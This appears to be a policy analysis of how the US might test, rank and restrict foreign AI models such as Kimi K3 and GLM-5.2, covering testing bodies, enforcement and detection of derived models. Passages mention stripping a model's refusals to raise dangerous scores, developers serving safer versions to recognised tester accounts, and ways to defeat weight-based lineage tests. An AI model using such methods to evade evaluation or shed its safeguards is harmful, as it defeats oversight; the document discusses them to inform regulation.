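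A model's position can also change while the model stays the same, so even an accurate test result needs a date. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third to ninth in one ranking between July and September, as developers released better models. The lag between countries changes too. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, with a range of four to 14 months. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

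### What further training can add or remove

For an open-weight model, the tester has to consider the versions other people could make from it. Someone could remove the model's refusals, which would raise its score on any task it had been refusing. When CAISI measured ability, it switched off the American models' external filters but left every model's trained refusals in place. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores, because the model hadn't refused CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, but it could matter much more in biology.

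Further training can also add skills, as Harvey reported after retraining K3 for legal work. These are harder to allow for, because a tester can't try every kind of training. Successive versions of one developer's model give some idea of how quickly ability can change. Willison (2026) quotes a September test in which Anthropic found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 sometimes completed a difficult type of exploit that GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, never did. This is evidence of what a well-funded developer can do, but an outsider with a small budget might achieve much less.

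A rule could deal with this by requiring two test results, one for the model as published and one for the model after a fixed amount of further training. For example, testers might get $100,000 to remove the model's refusals and train it on the dangerous task. The budget would be somewhat arbitrary, but without one the tester would have to guess what the most determined user could achieve. The second test matters less for closed models, because their developers control who can retrain them.

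### A rule with a seven-month line

A rule might restrict any foreign model that is less than seven months behind the American frontier when it is released. By CAISI's overall estimates, that rule would restrict GLM-5.2, which was six months behind, and admit V4 Pro, which was eight months behind.

It is reasonable to assume that each estimate could be wrong by two months in either direction, because UK AISI's two sets of tests gave estimates for GLM-5.2 that differ by almost three months. On that assumption, GLM-5.2's true lag could be anywhere from four to eight months, and V4 Pro's from six to ten. Both ranges include the seven-month line, so GLM-5.2 might deserve admission after all, and V4 Pro might deserve restriction.

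The estimates still contain some information. If the errors follow a bell curve and 95% of them are within two months, there is about a 16% chance that GLM-5.2 is on the other side of the line, and the same chance for V4 Pro. A business might accept those odds when choosing a supplier, but they are poor for a government closing a market, especially when the developer can cite another official test with a different result.

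### Who should bear the doubt

#### Margins

A rule can leave a margin around the line. With a two-month margin, the government would restrict a model only if its estimated lag were below five months, and admit it without further questions only if the estimate were above nine. Models in between would get another test. A clause might read:

> The restriction applies if the Center estimates that a model is less than five months behind. If the estimate is between five and nine months, the Center shall arrange two further tests, and companies may offer the model until the Center has the results.

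Both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro would go on to further tests, as would the models behind many of the table's other estimates. This is the main weakness of a rule based on months. The distance between the best Chinese models and any plausible line tends to be about as large as the tests' error, so the first result often wouldn't show which side a model is on. A margin works better for a test on which models differ widely. For example, the strongest closed models were so far ahead of K3 at achieving arbitrary code execution that a threshold of ten ExploitBench tasks would leave plenty of room for error.

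#### Repeat tests

Averaging several tests reduces random errors. If four tests had independent errors of two months each, their average would have an error of one month, which would be only just small enough to distinguish a result of six or eight months from the line at seven. But running the same benchmarks four times wouldn't produce independent errors. If the questions were in GLM-5.2's training data, or if the software didn't suit the model, every run would have the same error.

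To be useful, a repeat test would have to change something, such as the tasks, the software or the team of testers. The rule should also set in advance how many tests to run and how to combine the results. Otherwise, officials who wanted to exclude Moonshot could keep testing until they got the result they wanted, and a developer could do the same to get its model admitted.

#### Burden of proof

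The law also has to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. In the seven-month example, this matters more than the estimates do:

| Rule | GLM-5.2 (4 to 8 months) | V4 Pro (6 to 10 months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the central estimate** | Restricted | Admitted |
| **The government must show a lag under 7 months** | Admitted | Admitted |
| **The developer must show a lag of at least 7 months** | Restricted | Restricted |

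Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and older closed models involves this choice. It resamples benchmark scores many times and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of the samples. This produces the average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model's central score to be higher would make the lag six months. A rule restricting models less than five months behind would restrict the average model under the first standard and admit it under the second, using the same data.

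The EU puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the model can stay on sale in the meantime. The stakes are higher if a developer that loses the dispute is shut out of the market. For a rule based on general ability, the government should probably bear the burden, because a mistaken restriction deprives businesses of a useful product and may not prevent any attack.

Tests of a specific dangerous ability are different, because success is much better evidence than failure. If a model writes an exploit that works, testers can run it to confirm the result, though they should check that the model didn't copy it from its training data. If the model fails, better prompts or a larger budget might still have produced a working exploit. The law could therefore require the government to show that a model has the ability before restricting it, without treating a failed attempt as proof that the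 model is safe.

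## Who tests a foreign model

If the government has to show that a model is dangerous before restricting it, a lot depends on who does the testing. The tester could be a government office, an industry-funded body under government supervision, or a private auditor with a government licence. The government could also accept results from a foreign or international body. Some tests only work if the developer has never seen them, and others are classified, so it matters whether the tester can handle secret material.

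| Tester | Expertise | Independence | Secret test material | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government office** | Good, but companies pay its staff's skills far better | Independent of companies, exposed to politicians | Can use classified tests | Can test in days, but officials may sit on the results | Taxpayers fund it |
| **Supervised industry body** | Potentially the best, since it could match company salaries | Better protected from politicians than from its members | Needs cleared staff and would attract spies | Probably fast, but only after Congress creates it | A levy on the industry |
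| **Licensed private auditors** | Varies between firms | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Limited without security clearances | Probably fast if the developer cooperates | Developers' fees, plus the cost of licensing |
| **Foreign or international body** | Strong in Britain, uneven elsewhere | Outside American politics, but not its own government's | Whatever close allies will share | Days with one partner, slow if many must agree | Low for the US, since partners share the work |

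### Current American arrangements

No current US arrangement requires foreign developers to submit models for testing. In practice, the government tests foreign models after release, and CAISI does most of this testing.

CAISI is also the government's main point of contact for companies on testing commercial AI, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and ExecutiveGov adds that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers don't have to get past refusals. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, and no foreign-owned developer is publicly known to have signed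 such an agreement.

The office is small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts it at $15 million. Thomas estimates that a very good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for 10 to 15 of them, with nothing left for computers. Just Security's August article estimates that $60 million a year would be enough for a robust office that regularly evaluated Chinese models. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the office in law and authorise its funding.

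More money wouldn't make CAISI independent of the White House. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has run the office since. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director. Kratsios had publicly accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic, so Moonshot could easily portray a bad result from those officials as biased.

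AP also reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the office more money and influence. CAISI has continued some public work. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the office. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a tool to help agencies judge a model's risk.

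#### The June order and the August framework

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of testing models' hacking abilities. They need only consult the Commerce Department. This suits classified tests, but it gives a minor role to the department whose staff have the most public experience of testing Chinese models.

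The order refers to "AI developers" without mentioning nationality, so its wording doesn't exclude Moonshot. But participation is voluntary, and a Chinese company is very unlikely to hand over an unreleased model.

The August framework, which puts the order into practice, is even less suited to foreign models because it excludes open models. One lobbyist told Axios it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) names only American companies as attending that month's White House meeting. Since the framework is secret, it's unclear whether a company from an allied country could take part.

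#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things:

1. controls to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers,
2. an internal team to check that the controls work,
3. an independent external auditor to check them as well, and
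4. a committee of independent board members to oversee the auditors' reports.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says companies can choose their own auditor, who needs no government licence. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

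All six companies are American. Not every American developer signed, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended the meeting without signing. The signatories accept that governments might later turn the commitments into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Such a law could cover foreign developers, but the accord doesn't mention that. Trump has since created a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027.

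### An industry body under government supervision

The administration considered a more formal system in July. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, describes plans for an independent regulator with input from industry. Thomas's Lawfare article explains in detail how such a regulator might work.

Thomas wants a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. Congress has set up such bodies for stockbrokers, futures traders, the electricity grid and horse racing. Every American developer above the threshold would have to join. Full-time staff would draft the rules, test models and audit developers, and a board would approve the rules and settle disputes.

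The board's design is meant to protect it from both companies and politicians:

- Members elect the industry's representatives, so a company doesn't automatically get a seat.
- Independent governors outnumber the industry's by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.
- New independent governors need majority support from both the industry's governors and the existing independent ones.
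- Terms last more than four years, and only the board can remove a governor.

Thomas prefers a private board because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. CAISI's recent history makes this argument more convincing. The supervising agency would still have a lot of power. It could veto new governors, approve or reject rules, and write a rule itself if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

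If a member disputed the staff's finding of a violation, the two sides would first try to settle. A member that lost a formal hearing could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. Thomas doesn't say whether a foreign developer, or an American company hosting its model, could appeal the same way.

#### Rules without a vote

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote and no seats on the board. Thomas gives several reasons:

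- Foreign nationals can't get the security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological tests require.
- Congress wouldn't let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.
- Foreign companies already list their shares on American stock exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

The clearance problem is a good reason to keep foreign staff away from secret tests, but a French company wouldn't need a clearance to vote on how developers report incidents. The stock exchange comparison is also imperfect, because Moonshot competes directly with the companies that would elect the industry's governors, while a foreign carmaker listed in New York doesn't usually compete with the exchange.

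Thomas thinks rivalry between members is useful, because some company will always want a rule enforced against the others. Among American members, rivalry also limits abuse, since a company that pushes for a harsh rule may later have to obey it. But foreign developers would have no vote, so members could favour rules that are easy for themselves and hard for foreign developers, such as a requirement to give testers access to a company's offices.

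FINRA's critics mostly complain that it is too soft on its members. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA didn't label any brokerage "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. An AI body could have the same fault and also be too hard on foreign developers.

Thomas's plan reduces this danger for open-weight models. The supervising agency would set the rules for them and could keep a registry of models that had passed publicly funded tests. Whether K3 was allowed would therefore depend mostly on government officials, although it would still have to meet domestic requirements that American companies had helped to write. The danger is greater for a closed foreign model, because the industry body would have to certify the version that Americans use.

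Thomas would build the supervising agency from the CAISI staff who test frontier models before release, but would leave CAISI's work on foreign adversaries' models at NIST. Two offices might then test the same Chinese model with different methods. Because estimates already differ so much, the law would need to specify which office's result counts.

#### Money and secrets

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that a well-chosen board is enough. They compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, writing that self-regulation "must not replace" a broader regulatory framework.

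Nguyen and colleagues propose that neutral funders pay for deciding what counts as "safe", AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and organisations such as the research institute RAND carry out the evaluations. Companies that provide money would also have to guarantee access to their models for several years, including models they use only internally.

Thomas would instead fund the industry body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to customers. Each developer would have less influence over the budget, and users of foreign models on American servers would contribute too. The levy doesn't fully answer the objection, since Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also develop models.

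Handling secret findings is another difficulty. A body with early access to every leading American model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing unclassified ratings, giving developers confidential findings about their own models, and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. But the government might not want to give a Chinese developer such as Moonshot even the confidential findings, because they could show the company, and perhaps Chinese intelligence, how the tests work. Without them, Moonshot would have trouble challenging a bad result or fixing its model.

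Their analysis also recommends certifying a developer's safety processes and continuing to monitor them, because models change too quickly to rely on a single test. That is sensible, but it can't work for a company that refuses to let auditors in.

### Licensed private auditors

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would rely on private auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI.

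The developer would first publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor would check whether the developer followed the plan and whether the plan reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The auditor would send its reports to CAISI, which could revoke the auditor's licence for losing its independence or using outdated methods. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the audits would take place twice a year and that the draft would shield auditors from liability. CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, and could pay technical experts more than normal government salaries.

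The main argument for this system, made by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, is that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator and use the same technology as the developers they audit. But the developer would choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor that was too strict might lose its client. CAISI's power to revoke licences would help only if CAISI had enough staff and independence to use it. The White House accord has no such safeguard.

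The summary has no separate rule for foreign developers, and its revenue threshold leaves the same gap for small laboratories as South Korea's rule on representatives. A larger company in Beijing could refuse to open its records, and an auditor can't tell from downloaded weights whether staff followed a safety plan. The system would work much better for a European developer that wanted American customers and was willing to cooperate.

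ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass. But independent audits are still being proposed. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an October plan from Senator Maria Cantwell that combines NIST standards, testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair in January.

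### Testing without the developer's consent

Testers can run an open-weight model without the developer's help, remove its safeguards, and repeat the tests as often as they like. The developer never sees the questions, so a government office can use classified ones.

Testing a closed foreign model through ordinary paid access causes several problems:

- Every question goes to the developer's servers. A test that had been secret may then end up in the next model's training data.
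- The developer might recognise the testers' account and close it, or give it a safer version of the model.
- Testers can't switch off filters that run on the developer's servers, so they may underestimate what the model could do without them.

Testers could use several ordinary-looking accounts and keep their most sensitive questions for models they can run themselves. They still couldn't be sure that a poor result reflected the model's real ability. If the developer refused to provide better access, a law could treat the refusal as a reason to keep the model out. This rule would be fairer if the developer could choose a tester from an allied country, since a foreign developer may have good reasons not to trust an American office.

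Neither method gives testers an uncooperative foreign developer's model before its public release, whereas an American developer can hand one over 30 days early. A rule therefore has to specify whether companies may offer the foreign model during testing. If they may not, the model is restricted for as long as testing takes, even if it would pass.

#### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week but took months to release the results. Its joint assessment with Britain of Moonshot's K3 came out much faster, a week after the company launched the hosted service.

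The Just Security article attributes the delay to indecisive leadership at Commerce. If that is right, the two cases differed mainly in what officials did with the results, and hiring more testers wouldn't have solved the problem. The K3 assessment was too narrow to show that a full evaluation takes only a week. CAISI published its much broader evaluation of GLM-5.2 the month after the model's release.

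A law could set a deadline for publication:

> The Center shall publish the result within 14 days of completing a test. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but it must state whether the model reached the threshold.

Without a deadline, an administration could delay a bad result during trade talks with Beijing, or a good one while it was trying to justify a ban.

The government could leave the testing to the American companies that host foreign models, but these companies have reported little testing so far. Just Security found only one case in which a major provider publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, when Microsoft announced that it would host DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves their safety to the customer. Hosts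 might test more if they were required to, but they would still have a commercial interest in the models passing.

### Recognising other countries' tests

The United States and nine other governments, including Britain's, already compare testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. Sharing methods helps members understand one another's results but doesn't oblige them to accept those results.

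Just Security recommends that close partners in the network regularly test new models together, as the US and Britain did with K3. It also recommends involving governments outside the network, such as India, Israel and Taiwan. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a joint result as American protectionism, and the US would benefit from Britain's larger testing budget. Joint testing of Chinese models is still fairly new. K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the British institute, which began work in 2023.

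Mutual recognition goes further, because one country relies on a test it took no part in. About 30 countries have joined such a system for computer security, called the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory tests a product, a national authority certifies the result, and the other members generally accept the certificate. They are only required to accept certificates for the less demanding levels of testing, and they can make exceptions for national security. Governments would probably set similar limits in AI agreements, accepting one another's routine tests but repeating those for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

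Thomas's long-term goal is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This could work well for a French or South Korean model, but it wouldn't work for K3 at present, because China's tests are mostly about content and Washington wouldn't trust Chinese regulators to judge a Chinese model's hacking abilities. Even friendly governments might be reluctant to fail a model from their own country's best-known AI company.

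For a model from outside the group, members could instead accept tests by any other member. If Britain tested the next Kimi model, the US could use the British results without repeating the work, and still decide for itself whether to allow the model. The two countries could agree that a model completed a simulated attack in one attempt out of ten and still disagree about whether that was too dangerous.

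Whether allies recognize US test results also depends on what kind of tester the US chooses. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be wary of an American body funded by AI companies, and propose reserving seats on it for allied governments. Those allies would probably accept a government office such as CAISI more readily, but they can't rely on results it doesn't publish or share.

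## How a restriction could be enforced on hosted and downloadable models

A failed test has no effect unless someone has a legal duty to act on it. Several businesses can be involved in getting Kimi K3 from Moonshot's computers in Beijing to an American user, and a rule can put the duty on any of them.

| Enforcement point | Whom the government could fine | What leaks past |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's own service** | The developer, if it has assets in the country | Resellers, foreign accounts and virtual private networks |
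| **App stores** | Apple and Google | The website, and apps that people have already installed |
| **Cloud hosts** | The host | Foreign hosts and private servers |
| **Model-routing services** | The router, such as OpenRouter | Accounts held directly with a host |
| **Download sites** | The site, such as Hugging Face | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks and earlier copies |
| **Businesses that build on the model** | The company selling the product | Products whose makers don't disclose the base model |
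| **Individual users** | The user | Nearly everyone, since private use is hard to see |

### From the developer to the user

Moonshot may have no American assets to seize, so enforcing a rule against its own service would depend on internet providers blocking the site or banks refusing payments. Some users would get around both. Anthropic bars users in China, but TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes proxy services there that resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

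American cloud hosts are a better target, at least for large models. Under the ICTS programme, a host that broke a Commerce Department order could face a civil fine of the greater of $377,700 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction. Running K3 also realistically requires an eight-chip server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, because its weights would fill the memory of about six of Nvidia's B300 chips.

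Cloud companies also rent out servers with no model installed, and a customer can load K3 onto one without telling anybody. A rule against offering K3 as a service wouldn't cover this. To cover it, the law would have to make cloud companies inspect their customers' private work, which would be much more intrusive than making them stop offering the model.

A routing service can drop a model in minutes, and its customers are used to switching. On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*.

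Enforcement would be weaker at download sites. Hugging Face could delete K3's page, but Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope, and file-sharing networks don't depend on any one company.

Just Security would apply its testing standards to coding platforms, business-software vendors and makers of the software that runs AI agents, as well as cloud providers. It rejects labelling alone for services that use Chinese models, because a label means little to customers who can't look up the model's test results.

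### What earlier restrictions achieved

#### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. Within a day, the DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Xinhua's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025) credits Italy with the removal, but the head of the authority told ANSA (2025) that he didn't know whether his office had caused it. DeepSeek later said it had itself withdrawn the app, and claimed that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU privacy law didn't apply to it. The authority found these answers inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

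The removal had obvious gaps. Xinhua reported at the time that the app still worked for people who had already installed it. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* adds that the website stayed open, apart from a limit on new accounts that DeepSeek blamed on cyberattacks.

A similar removal achieved more in South Korea. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there on 15 February 2025 on the privacy regulator's advice. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, without users' consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. Removal seems to work best as pressure on a company that wants the customers back. People in both countries could download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 throughout.

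#### Kaspersky

The American ban on Kaspersky, which was based on the company's exposure to Russian law, went much further. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July 2024 and stop updating existing copies on 29 September. The company left the US market and transferred roughly a million customers to the antivirus product UltraAV. Many of them were surprised to find it installed automatically.

People who kept using Kaspersky's software faced no penalty, but they had good reason to stop, because an antivirus program that can't be updated to detect new viruses soon becomes useless. A downloaded copy of K3, by contrast, will write code as well in 2028 as it did the day it was released, even if newer models are much better.

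#### TikTok

The TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025, applied to app stores and hosting companies. They risked a fine of $5,000 for every American user, or $850 billion for all 170 million. Apple and Google removed the app as the law took effect on 19 January, and TikTok itself went offline for about half a day. The service came back when Donald Trump, who took office the next day, promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google didn't restore the app to their stores until 13 February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they wouldn't be punished.

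Trump extended the pause on enforcing the TikTok law four times. The law went unenforced for a year, until ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture in January 2026, keeping a stake of just under 20%.

This is good evidence that threatening a few large companies with a huge fine works, since they obeyed within hours, before the government had fined anybody. It also shows that a president can suspend such a rule with just a handful of letters. An American host of K3 in the same position would have to decide whether to trust a promise that a later administration might not honour.

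### Certification, registration and attestation

Thomas would put the legal duty on the American companies that supply foreign models. For a closed model, Congress would forbid cloud hosts, companies that resell access, and other deployers to offer it unless the industry body had certified the version that Americans use. For open-weight models, the supervising agency would run a registry:

1. The agency tests an open-weight model at public expense against the requirements that apply to domestic models.
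2. If the model passes, it goes on the registry. Companies may deploy only registered models.
3. If it fails, a company can propose a remedy, such as an added filter, and pay for another test.
4. Each deployer attests, under penalty, that it hasn't fine-tuned the model in a way that weakens its safeguards or makes it more dangerous.

The developer plays no part in this, so K3 could be added to the registry even if Moonshot ignored the process. Public funding also saves twenty hosts from each paying for the same test. Thomas accepts that a determined user will still get an unregistered model and that the rule would cover businesses better than individuals.

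The attestation is easy to check for an unmodified copy. The registry could publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters even a single number in them. An inspector with access to the host's server could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. Hosts often compress models to save money, which also changes the hash, so the registry would need separate entries for the common compressed versions.

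The attestation works less well for a company that has changed a model substantially. Cursor trained Composer 2 to write and run code over long tasks, and those skills are also useful for writing exploits. Without testing, Cursor couldn't honestly promise that it hadn't made the model more dangerous. A security company that had trained K3 to find software flaws couldn't make the promise at all, although defenders might badly need that model. Thomas doesn't set out a separate route for such a company, but the obvious one is to let it submit its version for separate testing, perhaps with approval limited to vetted customers.

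### When a modified model counts as new

Deciding which versions need their own test is partly arbitrary. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They describe two ways to measure the change. A regulator can compare the two models' overall abilities or their answers to individual questions. Or it can use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation or data used in the modification. They leave policymakers to set the threshold.

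The EU's threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is a proxy of this kind. If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Freshfields. A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the threshold takes on all the duties attached to such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

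#### Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a heavily modified version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 using its own tests of candidate models' coding knowledge and ability to predict Cursor's code. It then continued the pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions with its product.

VentureBeat reports that, according to a Cursor executive, about a quarter of the total compute came from the Kimi base. Cursor therefore added about three times the compute used for the base, or about nine times the EU's threshold. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights, and *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%.

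A derivative can also cross a threshold that its base model stayed under. If training Kimi K2.5 took at least 3 × 10^24 operations, the estimate for its predecessor K2, then its derivative Composer 2 would have taken at least 1.2 × 10^25 in total. That is above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, if the base model's training counts towards the total.

Compute still misses cheap but dangerous changes, such as removing a model's refusals. A better rule would also consider what the modification was for:

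> A company that offers a modified version of a registered model must submit it for a new test if the modification used more than one-tenth of the original's training compute, trained the model on hacking or dangerous biology, or reduced its refusals. For any other modification, the company must keep a record of its training data and sign an attestation.

Cursor would have to submit Composer 2 under this clause, while a company that had lightly trained K3 to write in its house style would only have to sign. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and a regulator could adjust it after seeing how much the tested derivatives' abilities had changed.

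The company that changes a model should have to get it retested, because it has the training data and knows what it was trying to do. Cursor got Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, in what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks could easily check whether Cursor's Composer 2 was on the registry, but it would be less able to judge how Cursor's training had changed the model. Anonymous derivatives on Hugging Face are a harder case, but the first company to offer one commercially could be responsible for getting it tested.

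### Showing that one model descends from another

These rules depend on companies disclosing which models they built on, and many don't. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent model.

Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 either. A developer found the connection within hours by intercepting the product's traffic and reading the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, VentureBeat notes, and soon blocked it again. A regulator can't count on companies leaving the original model's name visible, so it would need some way to test whether one model was derived from another.

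#### Comparing weights

A model usually keeps traces of its parent's weights through later training. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, look for them in pairs of matrices inside each layer. One matrix, W_in, carries the layer's input to a set of hidden units, and the other, W_out, carries the result back. The test has four steps:

1. Multiply the two matrices to get M = W_out W_in.
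2. Subtract the part that independently trained models also share: R = M − (tr(M)/d) I. Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, d is its width, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Match up the layers of the two models and measure how similar each pair of R matrices is. Identical matrices score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.
4. Average the scores.

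Someone trying to disguise a model could reorder its hidden units, or double W_in and halve W_out. Neither trick changes M, so the score stays the same.

Thakur and Khoury tried the test on 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters each. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The test also correctly sorted ten public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 into three relatives and seven non-relatives. These results are strong, but they may not hold for Kimi K2.5, which is about 35,000 times larger than the models in the 45 pairs.

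The guarantee against false matches is also fairly weak. The test declares two models related if their score is higher than the highest score between the reference model and n independently trained ones. This limits the chance of a false match to 1 in n + 1, or 12.5% with seven independent models. Reaching 1% would take 99 independent models, all with the same number of layers and width, and far fewer than that exist at the size of Kimi K2.5.

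The modelDNA tool is more practical for screening. It reads a sample of a model's file, compares it with 37 known base models and returns a result in about two minutes. In Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. A tool that falsely matches nearly 3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no false matches in that test, even if the pairs were independent.

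It can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. For one merge of three parents, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published shares. This would help a regulator deal with a company that had mixed an unregistered model into a registered one.

The tool cannot detect every derived model, however. It found no match for SOLAR, a model made by expanding a 32-layer parent to 48 layers. Reordering or rotating the weights defeats three of its four measures. No comparison of weights can detect distillation into a model trained from scratch, because the new model inherits none of the old one's weights. To enforce the Senate defence bill's clause on models "substantially derived" through distillation, the government would need other evidence, such as account records from the developer whose model was distilled.

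#### Comparing answers

Cursor hasn't published Composer 2's weights, so a regulator without the company's cooperation could study only the model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) does this with 40 multiple-choice questions that the suspected parent model reliably gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model usually doesn't. A model that makes the same unusual mistakes is probably a relative. Scholars similarly trace copied errors to work out how old manuscripts are related.

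In one example, a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of the 40 questions. A model that Zhang and colleagues class as unrelated matched Qwen2.5-7B on ten, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma caught 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. At those rates, if a regulator screened 1,000 products and 50 were built on a restricted model, it would catch about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag about ten others. Nearly a fifth of the flagged products would therefore be false positives.

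The models in the study had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and none of their developers was trying to fool the test. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on a test result alone. *TokenPrint* (2026), which fingerprints 32 models by their outputs, finds that this kind of evidence can't reliably establish a model's exact origin.

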